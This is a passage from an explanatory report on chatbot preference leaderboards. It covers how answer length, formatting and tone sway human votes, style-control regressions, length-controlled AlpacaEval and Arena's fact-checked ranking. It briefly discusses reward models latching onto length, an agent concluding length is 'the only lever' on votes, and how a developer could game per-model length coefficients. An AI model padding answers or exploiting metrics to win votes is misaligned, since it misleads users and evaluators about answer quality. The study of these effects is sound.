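A group's stated wishes are a poor substitute for its votes, because people may not vote for what they ask for. *HumT DumT* (2025) used PRISM's preference data to test whether some groups preferred more human-like answers. It found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. However, the two studies measured different things, and there could still be differences too small to detect.

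There is much less evidence on language and profession. HUMAINE covers two mainly English-speaking countries, and everyone in the PRISM sample spoke English. Scale AI's figures on education don't show whether a nurse and a programmer with similar levels of education would prefer the same model.

### One ranking or several

A single ranking makes the best use of limited votes. If an organiser divided 10,000 votes on a pair of models equally among 22 groups, the interval around a moderate lead would grow from about ±7 points to about ±33 for each group. That would hide most differences between leading models. Separate rankings also give developers more chances to find and advertise one they top. And a company that offers everyone the same default model still has to choose one model.

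A single ranking depends on who votes. Suppose people under 35 choose model A over model B 60% of the time, people 55 and over choose it 40% of the time, and everyone in between is evenly split. With Scale AI's mix of ages, A would win 55% of votes and lead by 35 rating points, but if the three age groups were the same size, the models would tie.

Weighting votes to match the population, as Petrova's team did, fixes that imbalance, but it doesn't help a reader whose group prefers the losing model. It also doesn't show how strongly people feel, so a mild preference among most voters can outweigh a serious objection from a few. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale worry that training a model on pooled votes has the same effect, and suggest that developers consider letting models adapt to different values.

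Ranking models separately for each group requires enough votes to show that a disagreement between groups is real. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looked for pairs of models on which different groups had opposite preferences, and found considerable variation between groups in Arena's data. It also analysed HUMAINE votes on 15 models, where one ethnic group had only 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 per pair. If a group prefers one model 55% of the time, the other model will still win the majority in about a third of 13-vote samples.

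The most useful approach is probably to publish one overall ranking, weighted to match a stated population, and separate rankings for groups that clearly differ and have enough votes. So far, the case for separate rankings is strongest for age groups. For example, a library choosing a chatbot for retired visitors would learn more from the ranking for people 55 and over than from the overall one. Because age and country predict little about any one person's preferences, someone choosing a model for personal use can learn more by comparing a few models on their own prompts.

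## Why longer and better-formatted answers win votes

Longer answers and answers with more bold text, lists and headings tend to win votes. It's hard to tell how much of that advantage comes from style, because these answers often also contain more information and come from better models.

### How often the longer answer wins

For *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each spent up to six days in autumn 2026 training the same base model to be a chatbot. People at a conference and online then compared the ten chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own version, without seeing their names. In the 999 decisive votes where the two answers differed in length, people chose the longer one 72% of the time. The longer answer won 57% of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The organisers counted only votes cast after the voter had had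 time to read both answers, so instant clicks can't explain the result.

Models with longer median answers also tended to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the ten models. The rank correlation between rating and benchmark progress, which is how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version a model had closed, was 0.73. With ten models, a correlation above about 0.65 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 0.78 and 0.73 is too small to show that answer length tracked ratings more closely.

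Some of the losing answers were short because something had gone wrong. The lowest-rated chatbot gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time. Another used so much hidden reasoning that it reached its limit in 8.6% of its answers, and the site had to ask it for a final answer. People who reject answers like these don't necessarily prefer longer ones.

Other collections of human votes show a weaker preference for longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions that OpenAI had paid people to compare. In *SocialArena*'s role-play comparisons, the longer answer won 51% of the time.

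*RSI Arena* also estimated the effect of each style feature, holding the models' strengths and the other features equal, using the regression explained in the next section. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 18% higher odds of winning, but the interval ran from 4% lower to 45% higher. List items raised the odds by 34% and bold text by 25%, while headings made no difference. In a second round of voting that October, length raised the odds by 48% and lists by 25%, while bold text had no effect. With only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, the regression probably couldn't reliably divide the credit between features that tend to appear together. That is a likelier explanation for the change in bold text's effect than a shift in people's taste within a few weeks.

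Before the second round, each agent had received the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The results were more mixed than that:

- The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 rating points to 35.
- The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on NVIDIA's version, though its answers stayed about the same length.
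- The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's version.

These ratings adjust for length and formatting, so the DeepSeek chatbot's longer answers were probably better in other ways too. A 61-token answer has little room for explanation.

### 137,000 votes in French

*What Wins a Vote?* has far more data. It uses 137,293 decisive votes from the French site compar:IA, and its main analyses cover 116 models. It measures only the text that was on the page when the person voted, in three groups of features:

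- **formatting:** bold text, headings, lists, code blocks and emoji
- **length:** the number of tokens
- **language:** readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary

The main measure of vocabulary is the average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. Longer answers repeat more words overall, but measuring short stretches largely removes that effect.

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed the odds of winning. The estimates in every column control for model strength.

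| Feature | On its own | Other formatting held equal | Length and language also held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

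Most of the formatting effects shrink when the analysis accounts for the other features, because an answer with many lists usually also has headings, bold text and more words. The effects of bold text and varied vocabulary shrink least. Readability and average sentence length make no clear difference.

These effects are small for any one vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%, and a 16.8% increase raises it to 53.9%. Adding length and language to a regression that already included formatting increased the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. But an answer can benefit from several of these features at once, and small advantages matter when leading models are only a few points apart.

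Varied vocabulary may reflect substance rather than style, because an answer that covers more specific points will use more different words. When the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, the effect fell only to 13.3%, but ordinary technical terms could still account for some of it.

Extra length helped short answers most. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. That makes sense if people want a complete answer but lose interest in any text beyond that.

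The effect of formatting seemed to depend on the task. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. Bold text helped with explanations and advice but not with translations, where it has no obvious use. The researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules that left about a third of them unclassified, so these results are tentative.

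### Good answers or good models?

Models have recognisable formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how ChatGPT tends to bold key points in numbered lists and add headings, while Claude uses simpler lists. If people prefer ChatGPT's answers for their content, bold text will look popular too.

In the French data, when the researchers ignored which model wrote each answer, bold text raised the odds of winning by 29.1%, longer sentences by 23.7% and varied vocabulary by 32.3%. When they controlled for the models' strengths, those figures fell to 11.0%, 2.3% and 16.8%. So well over half of the apparent advantage of bold text came from differences between models.

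The remaining association between style and votes comes from variation in how a model presents its answers from one prompt to the next. Even this doesn't prove that bold text wins votes, because a model may use more of it when its answer contains more information or when it has interpreted the question more accurately.

Adjusting for style, with all the measured features held equal, moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. If style had been hiding the models' real abilities, the adjusted ranking should be closer to independent tests.

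The researchers compared three versions of their ranking with outside rankings. The table gives the rank correlations for the two largest comparisons with capability tests and for Arena's overall rankings.

| Outside ranking | Models in both | Unadjusted | Formatting held equal | All features held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
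| GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| Arena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Arena, adjusted for style | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly weakened the match with all seven capability benchmarks in the study and slightly strengthened it with all four of the Arena rankings. Each of these changes could be due to chance. Adjusting for all the features weakened the match with six of the seven benchmarks, which suggests that the full adjustment removes some real quality along with style. The comparison with the Epoch index doesn't show whether GPT-5.3's jump to first was justified, because it wasn't among the 38 models.

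### Same content, different presentation

An experiment can do what these regressions can't, by changing the presentation and keeping the content the same.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length this way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 short questions from Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer without changing anything else, and rewrote the long version to be shorter again. Three paid raters compared the two rewritten versions of each answer. Because both versions were rewrites, clumsy rewriting was less likely to count against only one of them.

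The raters preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. With about 100 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so they clearly preferred the shorter version. Reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

The longer answers didn't have exactly the same content as the shorter ones. In one published example, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise also recommended at least 30 minutes a day. Extra details like that should have helped the longer version, but it still lost. The raters also had to justify their choices in writing, so they probably read more carefully than most visitors to a voting site. The experiment shows that people dislike padding when they're paying attention, but it didn't test how they choose when they're skimming.

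The evidence on formatting is contradictory. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) and one other person compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so they may have had no preference. They agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded the votes of a third person, who had chosen the first answer every time. Most of the LLM judges in the study favored Markdown far more than the people did, so their votes are a poor guide to human taste in formatting.

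Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger human preference for structure. Reward models chose the version with more lists and structure in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The researchers told raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", which may have made them value formatting more. The paper also prints the wrong instruction for producing the less structured version, one about removing flattery, so it's hard to know exactly how the two versions differed.

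In a sample of real training data from the same study, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. That figure is closer to what happens in practice, but the two answers could also differ in content.

### Four explanations

**Longer answers have room for more content**, such as an example, a warning or a second option. This would explain why people often prefer naturally longer answers but reject padded ones. It also fits the French finding that extra length helps short answers most. In Stiennon's experiment, length explained part of the vote-trained summaries' lead.

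**Stronger models write more.** Developers have trained models on human preferences for years, and that training can make answers both better and longer. Singhal and colleagues showed how answers get longer by training reward models on three sets of preferences, then training small language models to score well with those reward models.

| Preferences used | Pairs where the longer answer won | Average length before training | Average length after training |
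|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, judged by people | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Stack Exchange answers, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens |

The reward model turned the mild preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data into a strong one. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The trained model's scores rose, but only 2% of the improvement remained when comparing answers of similar length. Length was easier for the reward model to learn than most other differences between good and bad answers.

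The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for getting close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, language models acting as raters preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. This doesn't show what people would have chosen. The raters weren't just picking the longer answer, though. When the researchers had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest, those answers were longer still but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had apparently improved the answers in other ways.

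Training on preferences doesn't have to make answers longer. The researchers removed some pairs from the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The model trained on the remaining pairs wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated raters preferred it to the normally trained model 57% of the time. The same fix worked less well on the automatically generated data.

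**A long answer can look as if the model worked harder or knows more.** *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested this by varying the length of the explanations that came with a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. People who trust a longer answer more will presumably also tend to vote for it, though neither result comes from side-by-side votes.

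More text can also help people notice a mistake, up to a point. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people judged whether a model's answers to reasoning questions were correct. Some answers had sound reasoning but a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of these errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Only seven of the 15 answers contained errors, so each length had two or three, and the errors in the medium answers may have been easier to catch. The long answers had at most 150 words, far fewer than most answers on compar:IA.

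**Bold text and headings help people skim** by showing them where to look. In the French data, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one message but only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. *What Wins a Vote?* suggests that formatting may matter more when voters have little other information, whereas in a longer conversation they also see how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different needs or read more carefully.

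Skimming is sometimes reasonable. Schneider and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. Someone looking for one step in a set of instructions also has good reason to want it in bold.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations could be true at once, and collecting more ordinary votes won't show which ones are. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends that voting sites randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. Organisers could test the other explanations similarly.

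| Explanation | What to test | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers contain more | Shorten an answer without losing any points, then remove useful points without changing its length | People miss the points but not the extra words |
| Stronger models write more | Have one model write several answers to the same prompt | The preference for longer answers mostly disappears |
| People read length as effort | Add text that says nothing new, and record how long people spend reading | Padding wins votes, especially from people who read quickly |
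| Formatting helps people skim | Show the same words with and without formatting, and give some raters less time | Formatting wins more votes when time is short, and people find what they need faster |

The padding test is the most important one to repeat with ordinary visitors. Bharadwaj and colleagues have shown that careful raters mostly reject padding. If visitors who write their own prompts also reject it, much of the advantage of longer answers probably comes from their content. If visitors prefer it, a leaderboard built on their votes partly rewards padding.

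### When a preference for length isn't a bias

Length bias means preferring a longer answer by more than its extra content justifies. Someone who chooses a full recipe over a list of ingredients isn't showing length bias, even if the recipe is five times as long, and neither is a beginner who chooses an explanation with a worked example over one without.

Whether a longer answer is more useful depends on the person and the task. An experienced cook might find a list of ingredients more useful than a full recipe. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of prompts that call for short answers, cites research showing that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and want complex ones only for events that require them. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs one word, and three paragraphs on the history of Canberra would make it harder to find.

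A good test of extra text is whether the person would miss it. In the long note to Tokyo, the subject line is slightly useful because it saves the sender from writing one. An agenda is useful if it lists what the sender wants to discuss, but if the model made it up, the sender will have to delete it.

Voters may also underestimate the effort of reading long answers, because they read each one once and move on. If they used a chatbot all day, they would have to read that much text every time and might come to prefer the shorter answers they once voted against.

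## Correcting scores for style

A voting site can estimate how much length and formatting sway votes in general and remove that effect from each model's score. Arena does this with a method called style control, which is meant to show how the models would rank if their answers looked alike.

### Adding style to the regression

Style control has three steps:

1. For each vote, measure how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists.
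2. Add those differences to the Bradley-Terry regression, each with its own coefficient.
3. Estimate the coefficients and the models' strengths together, then rank the models by strength alone.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method on Arena, divides each difference by the two answers' total:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Here f is a count, such as the number of tokens. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the second pair.

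The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)))

where S is a model's strength and each w is the coefficient for one style feature. If the two answers have the same style, every z is zero and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula is left.

Suppose length is the only feature and its coefficient is 1.0, a figure invented for this example. Two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 300 tokens, so z is 300 ÷ 900, or 0.33. The difference in length alone gives the longer answer a 58% chance of winning, the same chance it would get from a lead of about 58 rating points.

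Suppose the model that writes 600 tokens wins 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points. Length accounts for 58 of those points, so the adjusted scores would put the model 12 points ahead. With that lead, it would be expected to win 52% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

The regression estimates the length coefficient mostly from how results change when the two models' relative lengths change from one prompt to the next. If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as the other, the votes between them couldn't show whether it won because of its strength or its length. If a model beats another 60% of the time when its answer is twice as long and 52% of the time when the lengths match, the coefficient is about 1.0. The program then uses one coefficient for every model on the leaderboard, including models that are long-winded on every prompt.

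Arena also divides each z by its standard deviation, so that the coefficients for length and headings are on the same scale. Its published coefficients therefore aren't comparable with the 1.0 in the example. If z for length had a standard deviation of 0.25, a coefficient of 1.0 in the example would be 0.25 on Arena's scale.

### What changed in August 2024

LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning, worth about 43 rating points. Lists had a coefficient of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019, which are worth three to five points each. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, which probably explains much of the apparent preference for lists.

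Before the adjustment, five models tied for sixth place. With length and formatting held equal, they ranked between fourth and eighteenth. The table shows four of them, along with Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length held equal | Formatting held equal | Both held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
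| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell the furthest. This matched a common complaint at the time that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and Claude too low. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both adjustments it rose only on hard prompts, from fourth to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first on those prompts.

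Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length had the larger coefficient. The size of an adjustment depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is, so Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals.

### From an option to the default

At first, visitors to Arena's leaderboard had to turn style control on. It has been on by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

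On 6 August 2025, Arena launched a leaderboard for models that search the web. On 26 August, it stopped correcting that board's scores for style and went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, though it didn't say how, and wanted to study the effect before correcting for it. One possible explanation is that longer search answers often cite more sources, which people have good reason to want.

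Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, image questions, search and documents. Readers can also try their own adjustments, because LMArena included an example of the style-controlled calculation in its free ranking software and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with length and formatting counts for each vote.

The unadjusted and adjusted rankings are useful for different decisions. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own chatbot won 39 of 65 comparisons with the one trained by GPT-6 Astra and lost 18. With length and formatting held equal, their scores were almost the same, at 1,061 and 1,054. The unadjusted result is more useful to someone choosing between the two chatbots as they are. If the adjustment is right, the adjusted scores are more useful to a developer who could change how either chatbot presents its answers.

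### A separate length coefficient for each model

Style control adapted an idea from AlpacaEval, an automated test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They replaced the difference in strengths with

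D = (S_m − S_b) + w_m × tanh(d/σ) + (r_m − r_b) × h

The first term compares the strengths of the model, m, and the baseline, b. In the second, d is the difference in length and σ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so extra length adds less and less. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer and 0.995 for an answer three standard deviations longer. In the last term, h is the difficulty of the instruction, and r allows difficulty to affect the two models differently. After fitting these terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

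They tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Unadjusted win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Adjusted win rate: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 23%, 50%, 64% | 42%, 50%, 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14%, 18%, 25% | 23%, 24%, 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9%, 16%, 24% | 18%, 25%, 30% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but poorly for Claude 2.1, whose win rate still varied by 12 percentage points, down from 15. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since shorter answers can leave out something useful.

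The adjusted scores also matched Arena's ranking of 38 models more closely. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain the improvement. Arena had not yet adjusted its own ranking. If the improvement is real, the most likely reason is that the LLM judge favored longer answers even more than Arena's voters did, so correcting for length brought its scores closer to their votes.

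If each model has its own length coefficient, a developer could raise a model's adjusted win rate by cutting its answers short whenever it was doing badly. The model would then lose mostly when its answers were short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficients small unless the data strongly support a larger one. Arena uses a single coefficient for all models, which is less flexible but can't easily be changed by one developer.

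### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Those win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The regression is, and it showed a much smaller effect of tone. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral tone, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference. Adjusting for style and tone together still changed the rankings noticeably. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

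Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had asked for them, with prompts such as "Roast me". This is a problem for the adjustment because the researchers had told Gemini to ignore the user's messages when it labelled the tone, so an insult that someone asked for got the same label as one that nobody wanted. A funny roast is a good answer to "Roast me", so in cases like this, controlling for tone also controls for whether the model did what the person asked.

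### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) adjusts for length, Markdown formatting and the time each answer takes to load. It uses the plain difference between the two answers rather than dividing that difference by their total, so 300 extra tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 300 tokens or 3,000. In its data, the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

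The ranking depends a good deal on which of the three features the adjustment includes.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, so the length adjustment hurt them most. With all three features included, OpenAI's o3 lost the four places that the formatting adjustment had given it, and the thinking version of Opus 4.1 fell only to third. Long answers usually take longer to load, so adjusting for length or loading time alone probably captures some of the other's effect.

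None of these rankings is obviously the right one. Choosing the features means judging what a model deserves credit for, and an organiser who chooses them after seeing the results could unintentionally favour a particular model. It's safer to choose the features beforehand and publish the unadjusted ranking too.

### When adjusting for length removes real merit

Every version of style control uses votes on answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality can have a common cause. Its example is a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right.

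Suppose showing the steps lengthens an answer from 300 to 600 tokens, and people choose the longer answer 58% of the time because it is more often correct. A regression that measures only length will give a coefficient of 1.0, the same as if people simply liked long answers. Correcting for length will then take 58 rating points off the lead of a model that always shows its steps over one that never does, even though the steps made the answers better.

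The error can also go the other way. Models may ramble when they don't know the answer. If so, long answers will win less often than we would expect from their length alone, so the length coefficient will be too small and the adjusted scores will still reward some padding.

LMSYS calls length a confounder, an outside factor that gets mixed up with a model's ability, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step on the way from the model to the vote. The second description fits better, because the model determines how long its answer is. Giving a long answer when a question needs one is part of answering well, so adjusting for length can remove credit for that skill along with credit for padding.

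It is hard to tell from votes alone how often this happens. The French study's comparison with outside tests suggests that adjusting scores for formatting does little harm, but that also adjusting for length and vocabulary removes some real differences in quality from the scores.

### Features that nobody counts

Arena's four features cover only part of an answer's style. A program can count the words and bullets in the long note to Tokyo, but those counts don't capture the warm greeting or the businesslike subject line, which may impress a hurried reader just as much. Style control might reduce the note's advantage, but finding the wrong time in it requires checking the facts, so the adjusted rankings still don't measure factual accuracy.

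Adding more style features to the regression doesn't necessarily improve the correction. A program can measure vocabulary, sentence length or how confident an answer sounds, but as the list grows, the features increasingly describe what the answer says. A regression with enough of them could explain nearly every vote, leaving almost nothing to attribute to the models' strength.

The published formula also gives odd results for small counts. One heading against none gives a z of 1, the largest possible value, and so does 20 headings against none, although most readers would see a big difference between an answer with one heading and an answer with 20.

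### One coefficient for everyone

Arena's formula assumes that extra length has the same effect on every prompt and every voter. The search leaderboard was one exception, and the French data contain others. For example, code blocks help in answers to programming questions but hurt in writing tasks.

Suppose people like long answers when they ask for an explanation and dislike them just as much when they ask a quick question. If half the prompts are of each kind, the single length coefficient will be about zero, and style control will leave the scores almost unchanged even though length swayed votes on both kinds of prompt. The same could happen if two groups of voters had opposite tastes.

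Fitting the coefficients separately for each type of prompt would help. LMArena has published a breakdown by category, and *What Wins a Vote?* ran separate regressions by task. LMArena also found that the overall coefficients were fairly stable in data from April to July 2025, but stability over time doesn't show that style has the same effect across different types of prompt.

With fewer votes, the coefficients are less certain, and so are the corrected scores. *RSI Arena* estimated its coefficients from its own votes instead of borrowing Arena's. In the first round, its interval for length meant that the right correction for a model whose answers were typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' could have been anywhere from adding 6 points to subtracting 64. A small evaluation might do better to report the models' typical answer lengths and leave the scores uncorrected.

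### Changing the answers instead of the scores

Varying length deliberately is the most direct way to measure its effect on human preferences. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and Markdown for this reason.

In a simple trial, one model answers each prompt twice, once when told to be brief and once when told to be detailed. The site shows the two answers side by side in random order and collects votes. Since the model and prompt are the same for both answers, neither the model's ability nor the question's difficulty can explain the result. If detail raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, about 2,200 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

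A site could also run the trial during ordinary comparisons by randomly instructing each model to be brief or detailed. Each model would then have a separate score for each instruction. If a model scores well on both, its rank probably isn't due to length.

This kind of trial measures the effect of asking for a longer answer, which usually changes the content too. Testing length alone requires rewriting an answer to make the same points in more words, as Bharadwaj's team tried to do, but even careful rewrites can add something new. Formatting is easier to test alone, because a program can remove bold and heading formatting without changing a word.

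Another approach is to count only the votes where the two answers' lengths were close, say within 10% of each other. This needs no coefficient or assumption about how the effect of length grows, but it discards votes. If one comparison in ten qualifies, 10,000 votes become 1,000, and the confidence interval around a moderate lead widens from about ±7 points to ±22.

The remaining pairs may also be unusual. If one model normally writes 600 tokens and the other 300, their lengths will match mainly on prompts that make the first unusually brief or the second unusually thorough. The result would apply to those prompts rather than typical ones. Matched pairs are probably most useful as a check on style control. If both methods show roughly the same lead, the adjustment is more believable. If the leads differ, the organiser should find out why before publishing an adjusted ranking.

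Organisers who pay their raters can also tell them to ignore length unless the extra text is useful. NVIDIA's separate scale for wordiness does something similar. Public voters are harder to instruct because they bring their own questions and ideas of a good answer, and few would read a page of guidelines before voting.

Instructions can also make raters overcorrect. A rater who has just read a warning about padding may mark down a long answer even when the length was necessary. An organiser can check for this by giving the warning to a random half of the raters and having both halves judge the same pairs. These pairs need to include some where the longer answer is longer only because it contains something the person asking needs.

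## When the preferred answer is the wrong one

A voter who picks the note that puts the Tokyo call at 7 p.m. may have missed the mistake, or may have seen it and preferred the note anyway. Style control can't identify either case, so someone has to check the facts separately to find out how often voters prefer answers with false content.

### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking to its text and search boards that combines votes with fact-checking. It works in four steps:

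1. Arena draws a random sample of comparisons.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims and keeps the ones that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The president's age qualifies, but an opinion of the president's performance doesn't.
3. A group of search agents, which are models that look things up online, estimates the probability that each claim is true.
4. Arena averages those probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

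If the averages for answers A and B are t_A and t_B, A's share of the win is

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

where T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. Arena then looks for a single set of Bradley-Terry strengths that fits both the votes and the fact-checks, by minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact-checks)

The weight on accuracy, w, is 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, that is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while the scores still reflect people's preferences. If the weight were 100%, a model's safest strategy would be to make no claims.

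By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. It found 87% of claims true on the text board and 89% on the search board. Text answers averaged five claims, and search answers nearly ten. If false claims were spread at random, about half of text answers with five claims and about two-thirds of search answers with ten would contain at least one. False claims probably cluster in the worst answers, so the real shares are likely to be lower.

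Models people preferred tended to be more accurate, but the link was weak. As Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. OpenAI was the only company whose main models had become steadily more accurate over time. The most accurate Gemini models were still the old 2.5 series, and Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than its predecessor, Grok 4. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the companies' positions may have changed.

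### What the accuracy score misses

The checker is an automated system. Arena adjusts the checker's probabilities using a set of claims with verified answers, so claims rated 90% likely should be true about nine times in ten. It can still make more mistakes on some subjects than others, for example where most web pages repeat the same error. Arena warns that the checking is "very pedantic". The checker can't verify statements about the conversation itself, such as an agent's claim that it ran all the tests.

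Averaging also lets extra true claims dilute a false one. For example, if three notes all give the wrong time in Tokyo, the two that add a table of correct times in other cities would have a higher average accuracy.

| Note | True claims | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Tokyo time only | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Wrong Tokyo time, four other cities | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Wrong Tokyo time, nine other cities | 9 of 10 | 90% |

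Any of these notes would make the colleague an hour late, but the third would score highest on accuracy. An answer with two false claims among 20 would also score 90%, while an answer with one false claim among five would score 80%. The average gives every claim equal weight, whether it is the time of the call or the time in a city that nobody asked about. Arena could address this by also publishing how often each model's answers contain a serious error.

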